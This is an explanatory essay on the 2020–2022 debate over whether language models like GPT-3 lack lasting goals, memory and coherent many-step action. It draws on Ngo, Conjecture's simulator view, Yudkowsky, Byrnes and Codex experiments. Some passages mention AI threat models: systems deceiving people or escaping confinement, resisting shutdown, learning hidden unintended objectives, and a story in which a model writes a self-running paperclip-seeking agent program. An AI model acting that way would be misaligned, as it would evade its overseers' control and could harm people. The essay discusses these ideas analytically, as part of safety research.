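# The doubt that language models lack long-term agency, memory and lasting goals

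## How GPT-3 worked and what the terms mean

Between 2020 and 2022, some people in and around AI safety doubted that making language models larger would be enough to produce general AI. They argued that the models had no goals of their own, no memory beyond a short stretch of text and no ability to act coherently over many steps. Most concluded that developers would have to add agency (the capacity to pursue an aim through a series of actions) in some other way.

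A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Much of the argument took shape around GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented it in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what output the network gives for an input.

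### One token at a time

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and often parts of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The network turns each input token into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes these lists through 96 layers in order. Lee and Trott's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* describes two steps inside each layer. The attention step moves information between positions in the text. In "John wants his bank to cash the", for example, it can add information about "John" to the numbers for "his". The feed-forward step works on each position separately and adds information from training. After the last layer, the network uses the numbers at the final position to calculate the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

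One pass through the 96 layers therefore gives one token. Ordinary software draws a token according to the probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the end of the input, and runs the network again. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) uses the example question "Should I eat this hot dog?" The first pass gives "Not". The second pass takes the question plus "Not" and gives "if". If every word counts as one token, the reply "Not if you're serious about that diet" takes seven passes. In practice, servers save intermediate results between passes to avoid repeating arithmetic, but those results depend only on the weights and the text so far, and nothing else carries over.

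Within a single pass, a language model can do some preparation for words beyond the next token. IBM's guide also describes a 2025 experiment on Claude, a later model from Anthropic. Researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found internal activity associated with "rabbit" while Claude was still producing the first words of that line. The experiment does not show whether a model can do anything similar over hours of work.

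### Why a second conversation starts blank

The weights do not change while people use the model. Everything specific to a conversation has to come in through the input, which has a maximum size called the context window. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, including the model's own output. Text outside the window has no effect on what the model writes next.

Brown and colleagues placed between 10 and 100 solved examples of a task in GPT-3's context window, followed by a new case for the model to complete. On one test, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 76% with no examples to 86% with several. The model's weights did not change, so the improvement lasted only as long as the examples stayed in the window.

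Lee and Trott recount an experiment that shows the difference between a fact in the weights and a fact in the window. A team at Brown University found a feed-forward layer in GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, that converted "Poland" into "Warsaw" when the prompt asked for the capital. When they switched that layer off, the model stopped answering "Warsaw". They then put "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" at the start of the prompt, and the model answered correctly again, probably because the attention step could copy the answer from there.

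Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that her daughter is allergic to nuts, and asks for a cake recipe. The recipe leaves out nuts because the allergy is part of the input. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks for a biscuit recipe. Monday's conversation did not change the weights, and the input contains only Tuesday's question, so the model is as likely to suggest almonds to her as to anyone else.

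Even on Monday, the model did not retain her first message while she typed her second. The chat software sent the first message again along with the second. This is still the normal arrangement in 2026. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their software to Claude, describes the interface as "stateless" by default, meaning that each request has to include the full conversation so far. A programmer can even write Claude's earlier replies, and Claude will continue from them. OpenAI likewise tells developers that every text generation request is independent of the others. Anthropic also has a trial option in which its servers store the text of the conversation, separately from the model's weights, until five minutes after the last request. Products that remember their users from week to week generally use software that saves information and puts the relevant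 part back into the context window.

### How training changes the weights

Developers set the weights in stages. The first is pretraining, which starts with random weights. The training program feeds in some text, such as "I like my coffee with cream and", compares the network's probabilities with the word that followed in the original ("sugar"), and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books, in about 100,000 rounds of adjustment. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands for one task. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so the network doesn't need a model answer to copy. The score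 can reflect how people rank different replies, as it did when OpenAI made ChatGPT from a successor of GPT-3 in 2022, or whether the model finished a task.

The GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested had only been pretrained. Given the hot dog question, it might well have continued in the voice of the person asking, with "Or should I eat this salad?", since many documents on the web continue that way. According to IBM, it took further training, in which people ranked the outputs, to get a model that reliably answers questions. A critic who said in 2020 that GPT-3 merely continued text was therefore describing its training fairly accurately. That description fits later models less well, because reinforcement learning rewards them for results.

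### Task length, context length and memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks, distinguishes between long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory, which people often treat as the same thing. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in its output.

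The length of a task is the number of decisions or actions between its start and its completion, whatever system attempts it. Later measurements of AI progress mostly use the time a skilled person would need, which is easier to compare across tasks. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take into account in a single pass. Memory is a property of the whole system, which has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available at a later one. That information can be in the context window, in an outside store such as a file, or in the weights.

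Task length, context length and long-term memory can vary independently. An agent might correct a thousand files one after another while its scaffold keeps only a half-page summary of progress, so the task is very long but the context stays short. Another system might accept an entire novel as input but retain nothing from it in the next session, so it has a long context but no long-term memory. An assistant that stores a user's preference for metric units and applies it to unrelated one-line questions has long-term memory, even though it never performs a long task.

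Long-term agency, memory and lasting goals are defined independently, but they affect each other in an actual system. If each step of a task adds 100 tokens of text, GPT-3's window is full after about 20 steps, and the system then needs either a larger window or somewhere to store its notes. With GPT-3, all three limits therefore tended to appear at about the same point, which is probably one reason early discussions treated them as one.

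### Three claims, each in two strengths

For the purpose of testing it, the doubt divides into three claims about language models:

- **No lasting goals.** They have no aim that keeps guiding behaviour across many steps, contexts or sessions.
- **No lasting memory.** Information they receive in use is lost once it leaves the context window.
- **No coherent many-step action.** They cannot carry a long series of actions through to the end. Chen and colleagues define coherence as consistency with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan for reaching it.

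Long-term agency and lasting goals are easy to confuse. An agent can keep the same goal throughout a task and still fail because an early mistake spoiled the later steps. It can also work competently for hours on something other than what its user asked for.

Each claim has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that scaling up pretraining (a bigger network, more text, more computing power) will not supply the missing ability. The stronger form adds that no other easy method can supply it either. To make this testable, "easy" can reasonably mean using ordinary software around the model, or further training that leaves its basic design alone. If the ability turns out to need a new kind of network or a new method of learning, the stronger form was right.

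OpenAI's researchers held something close to the weaker form of the doubt. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure prediction "is likely to hit limits", and that it might be better to think of useful systems, such as virtual assistants, as taking goal-directed actions. But they also listed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning among the promising remedies, which suggests they didn't think the gap would be hard to close. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on what GPT-3 implied, sets out the opposing view. According to the "strong scaling hypothesis", once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, because that behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The essay attributes a contrasting view to the AI company DeepMind, that researchers would have to invent and refine the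 necessary pieces one by one.

For goals, the weaker form of the doubt is that a larger network gets better at continuing text by people who want things, but doesn't acquire an aim that outlasts the text. The simplest remedy is for the scaffold to include a statement of the goal in every request. According to the stronger form, the agent will still show goal drift, a gradual departure from what it was told to do, and further training will not fix this. Some readers will object that a goal somebody else typed in is not the model's own. That distinction is fair, and it means that a test of whether an agent sticks to its instructions is weak evidence of whether a model would form an aim without any.

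The weaker claim about memory is close to true because of how the models are built. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, all with the same window of 2,048 tokens. Developers can widen the window, but that only delays the point at which something drops out of it, and the next conversation still starts blank. The dispute over memory is therefore about the stronger claim, and in particular whether notes in a file are enough or a capable agent needs continual learning, meaning lasting changes from experience, usually in the weights.

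Many-step action is a different case, because more pretraining could plausibly help. GPT-3's longer samples contradicted themselves and became incoherent. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a model that describes someone as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead. Few tokens depend on such mistakes, so they add very little to a model's average prediction error. But because they do add to it, a network that keeps getting better at prediction must eventually stop making them. Branwen had earlier doubted that this would happen in practice, since it could take more text than exists, or the networks could stop improving first. He took GPT-3's results as a sign that those doubts were mistaken. Even so, writing a consistent story doesn't show that a model can recover when a command fails at step 40 of a real task. The stronger form of the doubt can be tested more directly. If it is right,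 agents that combine a scaffold with further training should stall on long tasks, however well the underlying model does on short ones.

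## Arguments that text prediction gives no lasting goals

The usual argument that language models have no lasting goals is that pretraining rewards a network only for predicting text, so there is no obvious reason for it to acquire an aim of its own. Between 2020 and 2022, some people who accepted this argument found it reassuring, while others expected goals to arise anyway from the text itself or from the software around the model.

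### Ngo's six traits

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the most detailed version of the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks, would try to gain power over people. That depends partly on whether it would have goals. It might instead resemble a calculator, which answers arithmetic questions without having goals.

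Ngo distinguished a system's design objective, which is what its makers selected it to do well, from any goal the system itself has. Evolution gave insects the instincts that keep a complex colony running, but no insect has the goal of running a colony. Similarly, GPT-3's design objective is to predict the next token, but this doesn't establish whether GPT-3 has any goal of its own.

Answering that question requires a definition of having a goal, and Ngo found fault with three existing ones. Decision theorists describe an agent as maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. But practically any behaviour maximises some such function, even a stone's lying still, so the description rules almost nothing out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having goals whenever that helps to predict it. This works for people and animals because observers already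 know roughly what they want, but nobody knows this about a new kind of neural network. The definition from Evan Hubinger and colleagues requires a system to search internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo thought this was a promising start, but wondered what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents.

*AGI safety from first principles* instead breaks goal-directedness into six abilities:

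| Trait | What it requires | What lacking it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A detailed model of the world that leaves out the system itself |
| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answering system that only ever splits a question into smaller questions |
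| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule whatever the result |
| Scale | Sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future | A system that ignores the long-term effects of its actions |
| Coherence | Working as a unit towards the plan it judges best | A person whose desires conflict or keep changing |
| Flexibility | Adapting the plan as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

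A system can have each trait to a different degree. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist because it reroutes around congestion. Replying to readers, Ngo added that a goal-directed agent should score highly on most of the traits, though not necessarily all. It also has to keep a goal "for more than a few minutes", though not forever.

Ngo's central claim was that a system develops these six traits only if training selects for them, meaning that having them improves its score. In his view, they do not emerge just because a system becomes more intelligent. He could imagine language models that answered questions no human can answer and still had none of them. The human visual system is a partial precedent, since it does very useful processing without being goal-directed itself.

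Ngo also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often easy for AI, and the reverse. Understanding the world and acting on it seem inseparable to humans because evolution selected our ancestors for acting. An AI with a different history might learn to do science before it had anything like desires. This is fairly weak support for the claim about language models, because the standard examples of the paradox are skills such as walking and grasping, which people seldom describe in writing, whereas they often write about their goals.

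### Scoring GPT-3

The definitions in Ngo's essay make it possible to score GPT-3 trait by trait, though the essay doesn't do so. Suppose someone gives GPT-3 the text "The village hall needs a new roof by winter, so the committee decided to". A likely continuation has the committee hold a summer fair, apply for a grant and ask three builders for quotes.

GPT-3 scores close to zero on self-awareness. Its training text was written before it existed, so the text couldn't describe the finished model or where it would run. GPT-3 can write "I am a computer program", but given a different prompt it will just as readily write "I am the treasurer". Ngo himself suggested that an advanced language model might lack self-awareness.

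Planning is harder to judge. The continuation contains a sensible sequence of steps, and the network must have learned something about what leads to what to produce it. But the network wrote one plan, a token at a time, and there is no sign that it compared that plan with others. A low score above zero seems fair.

GPT-3 scores close to zero on consequentialism because it favours a token for being likely, not for leading to an outcome such as a repaired roof. If stories that begin this way usually end with rain ruining the fair, GPT-3 will tend to write that ending. It also scores close to zero on scale. The text can mention next winter or the next century, but effects that far in the future have no influence on which token comes next.

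The clearest evidence is that GPT-3 has no consistent identity or set of beliefs from one context to another. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed this out in *Philosophers On GPT-3* (July 2020), a collection of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. After the opening "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", GPT-3 calls itself Sarah and speaks well of science, but if the opening introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it calls itself Bob and speaks badly of science. Askell's explanation was that many different people wrote the training data.

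GPT-3 does best on flexibility. If someone adds that the council has refused the grant, its continuation reflects the refusal. But nothing keeps the aim fixed while the plan changes. GPT-3 might write that the committee looks for another funder or that it gives up and sells the building, depending on which the preceding text makes more likely.

These scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably score planning higher. But GPT-3 by itself seems unlikely to score highly on most of the traits, as Ngo's standard required.

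The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar view in his contribution to the collection. He wrote that GPT-3 "does not seem to have goals or preferences beyond completing text". He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents, or an engine that could drive many agents, and suggested that perhaps people should assess those agents for agency instead. If so, a low score for GPT-3 is weak evidence about a system built on top of it.

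### Whether theories of goal-seeking AI applied at all

Most work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, had assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. Researchers wrote about an AI's goals, its utility function, and its ability to deceive people or escape from confinement. Richard Kennaway, who followed the subject from outside, asked on a discussion forum whether any of this was relevant to GPT. He wrote of GPT-3, "I see none of these things", and described it as only a huge model trained on a huge amount of data to predict text. *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes his question at length.

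Alignment theory is meant for later, more capable systems, which is one possible answer to this doubt, but it leaves open whether a text predictor would ever become the sort of system the theory describes. A system can become more capable without gaining goals, as a graphing calculator would.

A better answer is that engineers wrote the calculator's program and know what it does, whereas nobody wrote GPT-3's. GPT-3's developers know what they rewarded, but the network could have learned some other objective that earned the same reward. Researchers had already seen this in a video game. They trained a character on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the character still ran to the right end.

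But the character's unintended goal was still a goal inside the game. Similarly, any odd objective inside GPT-3 would probably concern which tokens to produce, and something more would have to happen before it became an aim about the outside world. However, GPT-3 needs a fairly good model of the outside world to predict text well, so its objectives could in principle refer to things there. Neither side could look inside the network and check at the time, so the expectation that GPT-3 had no hidden aims was reasonable but unproven. Researchers have since tested for such aims directly, as a later section describes.

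### Two conclusions from the same observation

In September 2021 Ngo debated the question in a long text conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Both thought that GPT-3 was not very agentic, but they drew almost opposite lessons from this.

Ngo took GPT-3 as evidence that a system can be intelligent without having much agency, since GPT-3 had little agency but could handle a range of reasoning tasks. Developers might therefore build systems that understand the world much better than people do but do not pursue goals in it. They could then use these systems for research, including on how to make later AI safe.

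Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on enormous numbers of memorised, shallow patterns. He suspected that adding more layers would not produce true AGI, and attributed this to the property Ngo called "not agentic". He therefore accepted something like the weaker form of the doubt. But he expected whatever did reach AGI to be dangerous, because solving hard problems involves searching for actions that lead to a desired result, and the same ability works for many different results. He compared this to a system that drives red cars, which is very close to being able to drive blue cars without being trained on them.

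Ngo and Yudkowsky used mathematics as a test case. Ngo thought that mathematics, compared with running a company, was mostly pattern recognition. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematicians pursue goals constantly, for example by proving one result in order to reach another. Still, he allowed that someone might build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent.

Whether intelligence can be separated from agency affects what developers would do next. If it can, a company could keep improving its models for years without turning them into agents. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) instead describes action as a primary way of learning, and agency as a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent. Its examples include playing strategy games, piloting vehicles and writing programs. On that view, companies that want more intelligent models will end up training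 agents even if agency isn't their goal.

Ngo had already given reasons in 2020 to expect something similar. Humans developed general intelligence while trying to achieve things in an open-ended environment, and AI developers might copy that approach by training a system in a complex simulated world or through long text conversations. A system that thought further ahead would usually do better in these settings, so training would select for agency. Competition between several systems would strengthen that selection.

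Ngo also expected developers to have a commercial motive for building agentic systems. The broader the task, the more useful it is for an AI to work out for itself how to achieve the goal. A system that actively tries to help its users understand the world might be worth much more than one that only answers their questions accurately. If several training methods could lead to AGI, economic pressure would favour those that produced the most agentic systems. Ngo thought most safety researchers would prefer to begin with less agentic ones, but he didn't predict that this preference would prevail.

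### Characters with goals in a model without them

An essay from Conjecture offered a way to accept the argument about training and still explain why GPT-3 often seems to want things. It calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The two are related in the way the laws of physics are related to a student sitting an exam. Those laws govern everything the student does, but nobody judges them by the student's answers. Similarly, if a character in GPT-3's text wants revenge, it doesn't follow that GPT-3 does.

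The argument that the simulator has no such wants is based on how pretraining works. At each position in a training document, the network's error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. If that token is "roof" and the network gave it a probability of 0.25, the error is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. At the next position, the network receives the original text regardless of what it predicted. Its output therefore never affects what it reads next, and the error doesn't measure what that output leads to. Conjecture concluded that there is no reason to expect GPT to form preferences about the consequences of its output.

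This also counts against the popular compromise that GPT is an agent whose only goal is to predict text well. Pretraining never rewards the behaviour we would expect from such an agent, which includes making text easier to predict, for instance by steering conversations towards repetitive subjects, and resisting being switched off.

Conjecture summed up the position as the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose only objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, at any level of skill up to a limit set by the model's own power. A better predictor isn't limited to simulating better agents, because it also has to predict foolish people and things that aren't agents, such as the weather. A lot of text has no agent behind it in any useful sense. For example, predicting the year in a timestamp requires knowledge of the world, but not of what anyone wants.

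On this account, the model and a character it writes score differently on Ngo's six traits. A treasurer in a story about the village hall can compare several ways of raising money, choose the one with the best expected result and switch to another when the grant falls through. For the length of the scene, the treasurer might score well on planning, consequentialism and flexibility. But as Conjecture observed, such characters can disappear when the scene changes, so by default the treasurer's goal doesn't last. The model will just as readily write a builder who is trying to overcharge the committee.

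The account describes GPT only insofar as training produced a network that predicts text and does nothing else. It therefore can't show that no other objective developed during training, which was the worry raised by the coin in the video game. Conjecture said only that it had so far seen no evidence of a player behind the roles.

### A plan can be dangerous even if the model wants nothing

A character's short life is less of a safeguard if its plan takes effect outside the text. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, follows the owner of an advanced GPT. The model has no wants or memory, and each pass does no more than about ten seconds' worth of human thought. The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies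 with a short computer program.

The program prompts the same model for ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model for code to carry it out, then runs the code. Every prompt includes a fixed sentence giving the aim, which is to get the most paperclips by tomorrow. The program is a simple agent whose goal persists because that sentence is stored in an ordinary variable, so the model needs no lasting goal of its own. The model wrote the program because that was a good answer to the question. Leo Gao had already proposed building an agent around a language model in a 2020 essay, which a later section describes.

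The owner in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the owner had run it, from a harmless crash to a growing network of programs that improve one another. The story is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that any of this would work. It establishes only that a model having no goals doesn't guarantee that its output is safe, or that the output won't itself be an agent.

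Yudkowsky made a related point to Ngo in 2021. Ngo had asked about a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and has no wish to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system could be somewhat safer, but said that if someone described the real world to it as the hypothetical situation, it would produce a plan for the real world without any internal change. He attributed the danger to the structure of planning, not to whether the planner wants to carry out its plans.

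This argument can be taken too far. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* said the idea that agency is independent of the power to optimise is clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. Ngo's traits support the objection to some extent, since planning and choosing by consequences are a large part of what makes a search for solutions powerful. A model might have to be fairly strong on both to write a really effective paperclip program, but it still wouldn't need a goal that lasted beyond its answer.

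### Routes from prediction to goals

By 2022, AI safety researchers had listed at least five ways in which a language model could produce goal-directed behaviour.

The simplest way to get goal-directed behaviour from a language model is to have it imitate someone who is pursuing a goal. A user supplies the beginning of a text by such a person, and the model continues it. This was probably the most common method people used with the largest models in 2022. The results should be about as safe and clever as the person imitated, although Conjecture doubted that the person's cleverness was a strict limit.

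Its counterexample was the Decision Transformer, which also illustrates how a predictor can be used to choose actions by their outcomes. Researchers trained this model on records of actions and the scores they led to. They then specified a high score and had the model predict the actions that would come before it. According to Conjecture, it matched the best methods of its kind even when the recorded actions were random. Someone who wanted to fill a hall could use an ordinary language model in a similar way, by writing "At 8 pm the hall was full, because at 7 pm the committee" and then doing whatever the model filled in.

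Software can also choose the actions. An outer loop has the model predict the results of many possible actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result. The loop then contains the preference for one result over another, and the model only supplies forecasts.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. It may strengthen an agent that the model could already imitate, or create goal-directed behaviour from scratch.

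The remaining possibility is that goal-directed thinking develops during pretraining because it improves prediction. A network has limited capacity, so it has to choose which parts of a text to process closely and what to keep for later. It might predict better if it made some of those choices by working out their consequences, and training would then reinforce this way of choosing. This might later affect the network's behaviour outside prediction in unexpected ways. Even researchers who took this possibility seriously considered it more speculative than the other routes, and they had seen no worrying example of it.

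Only this last route conflicts with the claim that pretraining gives a model no goals. The others are compatible with it, because the goal comes from a prompt, a piece of software or further training. They also explain how a system that only outputs text could begin to act, which puzzled many newcomers. Somebody connects the model to software that runs the commands in its output, so writing a command has the same effect as carrying it out.

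### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument assumes that pretraining rewards a network only for predicting existing text, and that a network develops the traits of an agent only if training selects for them. If both assumptions are true, pretraining alone won't produce an agent, however large the network.

The training premise was true of the GPT-3 that people were discussing in 2020, but it applies only to pretraining. When a developer adds reinforcement learning, the network's own output determines its score, so the consequences of that output start to matter. Conjecture's reasoning about preferences is also limited to pretraining, and its essay lists the effect of such further training on a simulator as an open question. A later section covers how much difference this training made in practice.

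The selection premise is less secure, because it can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, an ability appears only if developers specifically reward it. GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its context window is a counterexample. Ngo himself brought up this result in a March 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, and called it perhaps the best example so far of a fundamental shift in what AI systems could do as they grew.

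On a looser reading of the selection premise, an ability appears only if it helps with whatever training does reward. GPT-3's learning from examples fits this reading, because documents are full of patterns that begin with a few cases and then continue. But people also write about their plans and how they turned out, so prediction should select for some grasp of planning and consequences too. It should not select for a single aim that lasts across documents, because pretraining rewards a network for imitating Sarah in one document and Bob in the next, and such an aim would make its predictions worse. The premise therefore supports the claim that GPT-3 lacks a lasting goal much better than the claim that it lacks the skills an agent needs.

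Ngo didn't expect training tasks to be as large or as long as the tasks people care about, but he thought goals learned on small tasks could generalise to larger ones. Some people try to influence what happens centuries from now, although evolution never selected anyone for that. A model trained to finish one-hour tasks might likewise come to care about what happens next month. This makes long-term goals more likely once a model has short-term ones, but it doesn't explain how a model that has only learned to predict would get short-term goals.

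Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) defend a version of the objection that a goal from outside is not the system's own. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, they argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. But their argument would presumably also apply to a system that competently pursued an assigned objective for ten years, so it can't settle whether an AI's goals last.

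The stronger form of the doubt, that no easy method can supply lasting goals, needs a further premise, which the texts on goals don't provide. If agents develop only when training selects for them, the natural remedy is to select for them. Ngo named environments that would do this and a commercial reason to use them. Chalmers thought it might be possible to connect language models to mechanisms that overcame their limits. By the 2022 interview, Ngo expected AI systems to become competent at tasks that take minutes, then hours, then perhaps a day, before they could manage tasks that take six months or a year. A defender of the stronger form would have to show that rewards for long tasks are too rare or too expensive to train on, or that a goal learned in training does not last outside it. Both are possible, but nobody had yet tested either claim on models of this kind.

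## Arguments from fixed weights, short memory and compounding errors

Some critics thought the way a language model works would limit it, whatever its training rewarded. Its weights do not change while people use it, it has a fixed number of layers, and it builds a long output from many small steps, any of which can go wrong. These critics expected these properties to stop a larger GPT-3 from learning as it went along, thinking long enough about hard problems, or finishing long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that training a network on long tasks might take far more computing power than training it on short ones.

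### Learning a new concept

Steve Byrnes, who studied the brain in his spare time with AI safety in mind, made the argument about weights in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). A transformer is the network design that GPT-3 uses. The essay is unusually specific about which parts of the design might be obstacles, but Byrnes had so little confidence in it that he almost deleted it before posting. In 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with most of it.

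Byrnes began with his view that the brain has a large collection of small models, which predict what we would observe if something were true, and that it makes sense of a new situation by searching for a combination that fits. For example, someone who reads about quantum capacitance, an idea from physics, is confused at first. After a couple of descriptions, they put together a picture of it from ideas they already have, and from then on they can build further ideas on it.

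Byrnes thought GPT-3 had learned to imitate this kind of search and had picked up human-like concepts. But it learned those concepts through tiny adjustments to its weights over an enormous amount of text. He was confident that a future GPT could learn to use "quantum capacitance" if many training documents used the term. He doubted that it could learn to use the concept properly from only one good explanation, and doubted even more that it could invent the concept.

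GPT-3 can learn a task from a few examples in its context window, and Byrnes accepted that text in the window can quickly change the network's temporary calculations. But he thought this would take the model only a couple of steps beyond the concepts common in its training text, and that going further required getting new ideas into the weights. He suggested that inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, many of which depend on earlier ones.

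Byrnes's limit of a couple of steps is a guess, unsupported by any experiment or calculation. It was reasonable for GPT-3, because 500 insights at 50 tokens each would take 25,000 tokens, about 12 times its context window. A larger window could hold them all, but a model may still not use an idea it has just read as well as one it learned in training. Byrnes also suggested that it would help if, when a model shows a hint of an insight, a person wrote 20 paragraphs that rely on it and fine-tuned the model on them. This is a slow, manual form of continual learning, which is covered in the section on memory experiments.

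Missing facts are easier to deal with than missing concepts. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022), a sceptical essay about larger successors to GPT-3, said DeepMind seemed to have solved the problem of missing facts with a system called RETRO. RETRO searches a database for passages related to the current text and gives them to the network as extra input, a technique called retrieval. Its database held 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. An engineer can add this morning's news to such a database without changing the weights. Retrieval could also find the one good explanation of quantum capacitance each time the term came up, but the model would still have to understand it, and Byrnes doubted that it would.

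### A fixed number of layers

Byrnes also thought that the number of layers limits how long a model can think. A person who can't find a camouflaged animal in a picture can keep staring until they see it. GPT-3 passes its input through 96 layers and then has to produce a token, however hard the question is. If those layers do the equivalent of the first 100 milliseconds of human thought, he argued, the model can never do more than that.

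Critics continued to make this argument after GPT-3. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected that language models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. The same year, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that models like GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, would never truly plan because their design is "static and feedforward". Among his examples was a simple puzzle in which researchers gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. GPT-4 answered wrongly; the solution is to change the 4 to a 6.

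One of Newport's readers replied that a model is feedforward only while generating a single token, and that feeding each token back in makes the whole process a loop. Written-out reasoning, which became widely known in 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting, uses this loop by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer. For the puzzle, a model could write that the total has to rise by 14, then that each extra 7 adds 7, then that it needs two more 7s. Each statement is fairly easy to produce once the earlier ones are in the input.

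Writing out its reasoning before answering gives a model more serial computation, meaning steps that have to wait for the results of earlier steps. If GPT-3 answers immediately, the first token of its answer depends on 96 layers in sequence. If it first writes 200 tokens of reasoning, that token can depend on 201 passes through those layers, or 19,296 layers in sequence. A model can do more computation on a harder problem by writing more, until its context window is full.

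A commenter had already raised this with Byrnes in 2020, after seeing examples in which GPT-3 solved a problem only when the prompt encouraged it to talk the problem through. Byrnes agreed that this helped somewhat. But he said that on each new pass the network has to recover the idea from the written words, which might take 30 of GPT-3's 96 layers, possibly leaving too few to build on it. The commenter asked why the other 66 wouldn't be enough, and whether people do something similar with working memory. Byrnes replied that more layers would allow more steps, but he still expected a limit.

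His point about recovering ideas correctly describes the design. A later pass can use saved results from earlier passes, but layer 10 can read only what layer 9 produced for the earlier tokens, never what layer 90 produced. Only the chosen token goes from the top of the network back to the bottom. A choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most about 16 bits of information, whereas each layer works with 12,288 numbers per token. Written-out reasoning is therefore a narrow channel. The claim that a model's thinking time is fixed is wrong, because a model can write out more reasoning, but only experiments can show how much it can achieve this way.

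Byrnes also worried about efficiency. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, examines possible moves with a hand-coded search procedure. He estimated, with low confidence, that a generic neural network imitating this procedure might be a million times less efficient. Another commenter suggested that a model that can write on a page can also write commands for a computer, so ordinary software can do the calculations that the network does badly.

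### Chaining simple instructions

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports a more measurable weakness in Codex, a GPT model with 12 billion weights that OpenAI trained further on public code. The researchers started with 13 simple text operations, each with a one-line description and a matching line of code. They joined several descriptions into one instruction and had Codex write a program that performed all of them.

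Three of the operations are converting the text to lowercase, removing every letter "e" and reversing the order of the words. Applied in that order, they turn "Every Green Tree" into "tr grn vry". A correct program has to get the order right as well as the operations. If it removes each "e" before converting to lowercase, the capital "E" remains and the result is "tr grn evry".

Each additional operation in an instruction cut the share of Codex's programs that were correct by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, an instruction with five operations would succeed between 1/16 and 1/81 as often as an instruction with one. By contrast, the researchers noted, a human programmer who can chain two operations should be able to chain any number. Codex also confused which operation applied to which variable. One instruction was to add 3 to *y*, subtract 4 from both *x* and *w*, and return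 the product of *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. Codex changed *y* and *x* correctly but left *w* alone, and then returned only *z* times *w*.

Some of the descriptions are ambiguous, which may have made Codex look slightly worse than it was. The official code for "remove every third character" removes the first, fourth and seventh characters, while many programmers would remove the third, sixth and ninth. The instruction to capitalise every other character has a similar problem. But even if Codex had failed every time one of these two operations came up, each added operation would have reduced its successes by only about 15%, whereas the measured reduction was between 50% and 67%.

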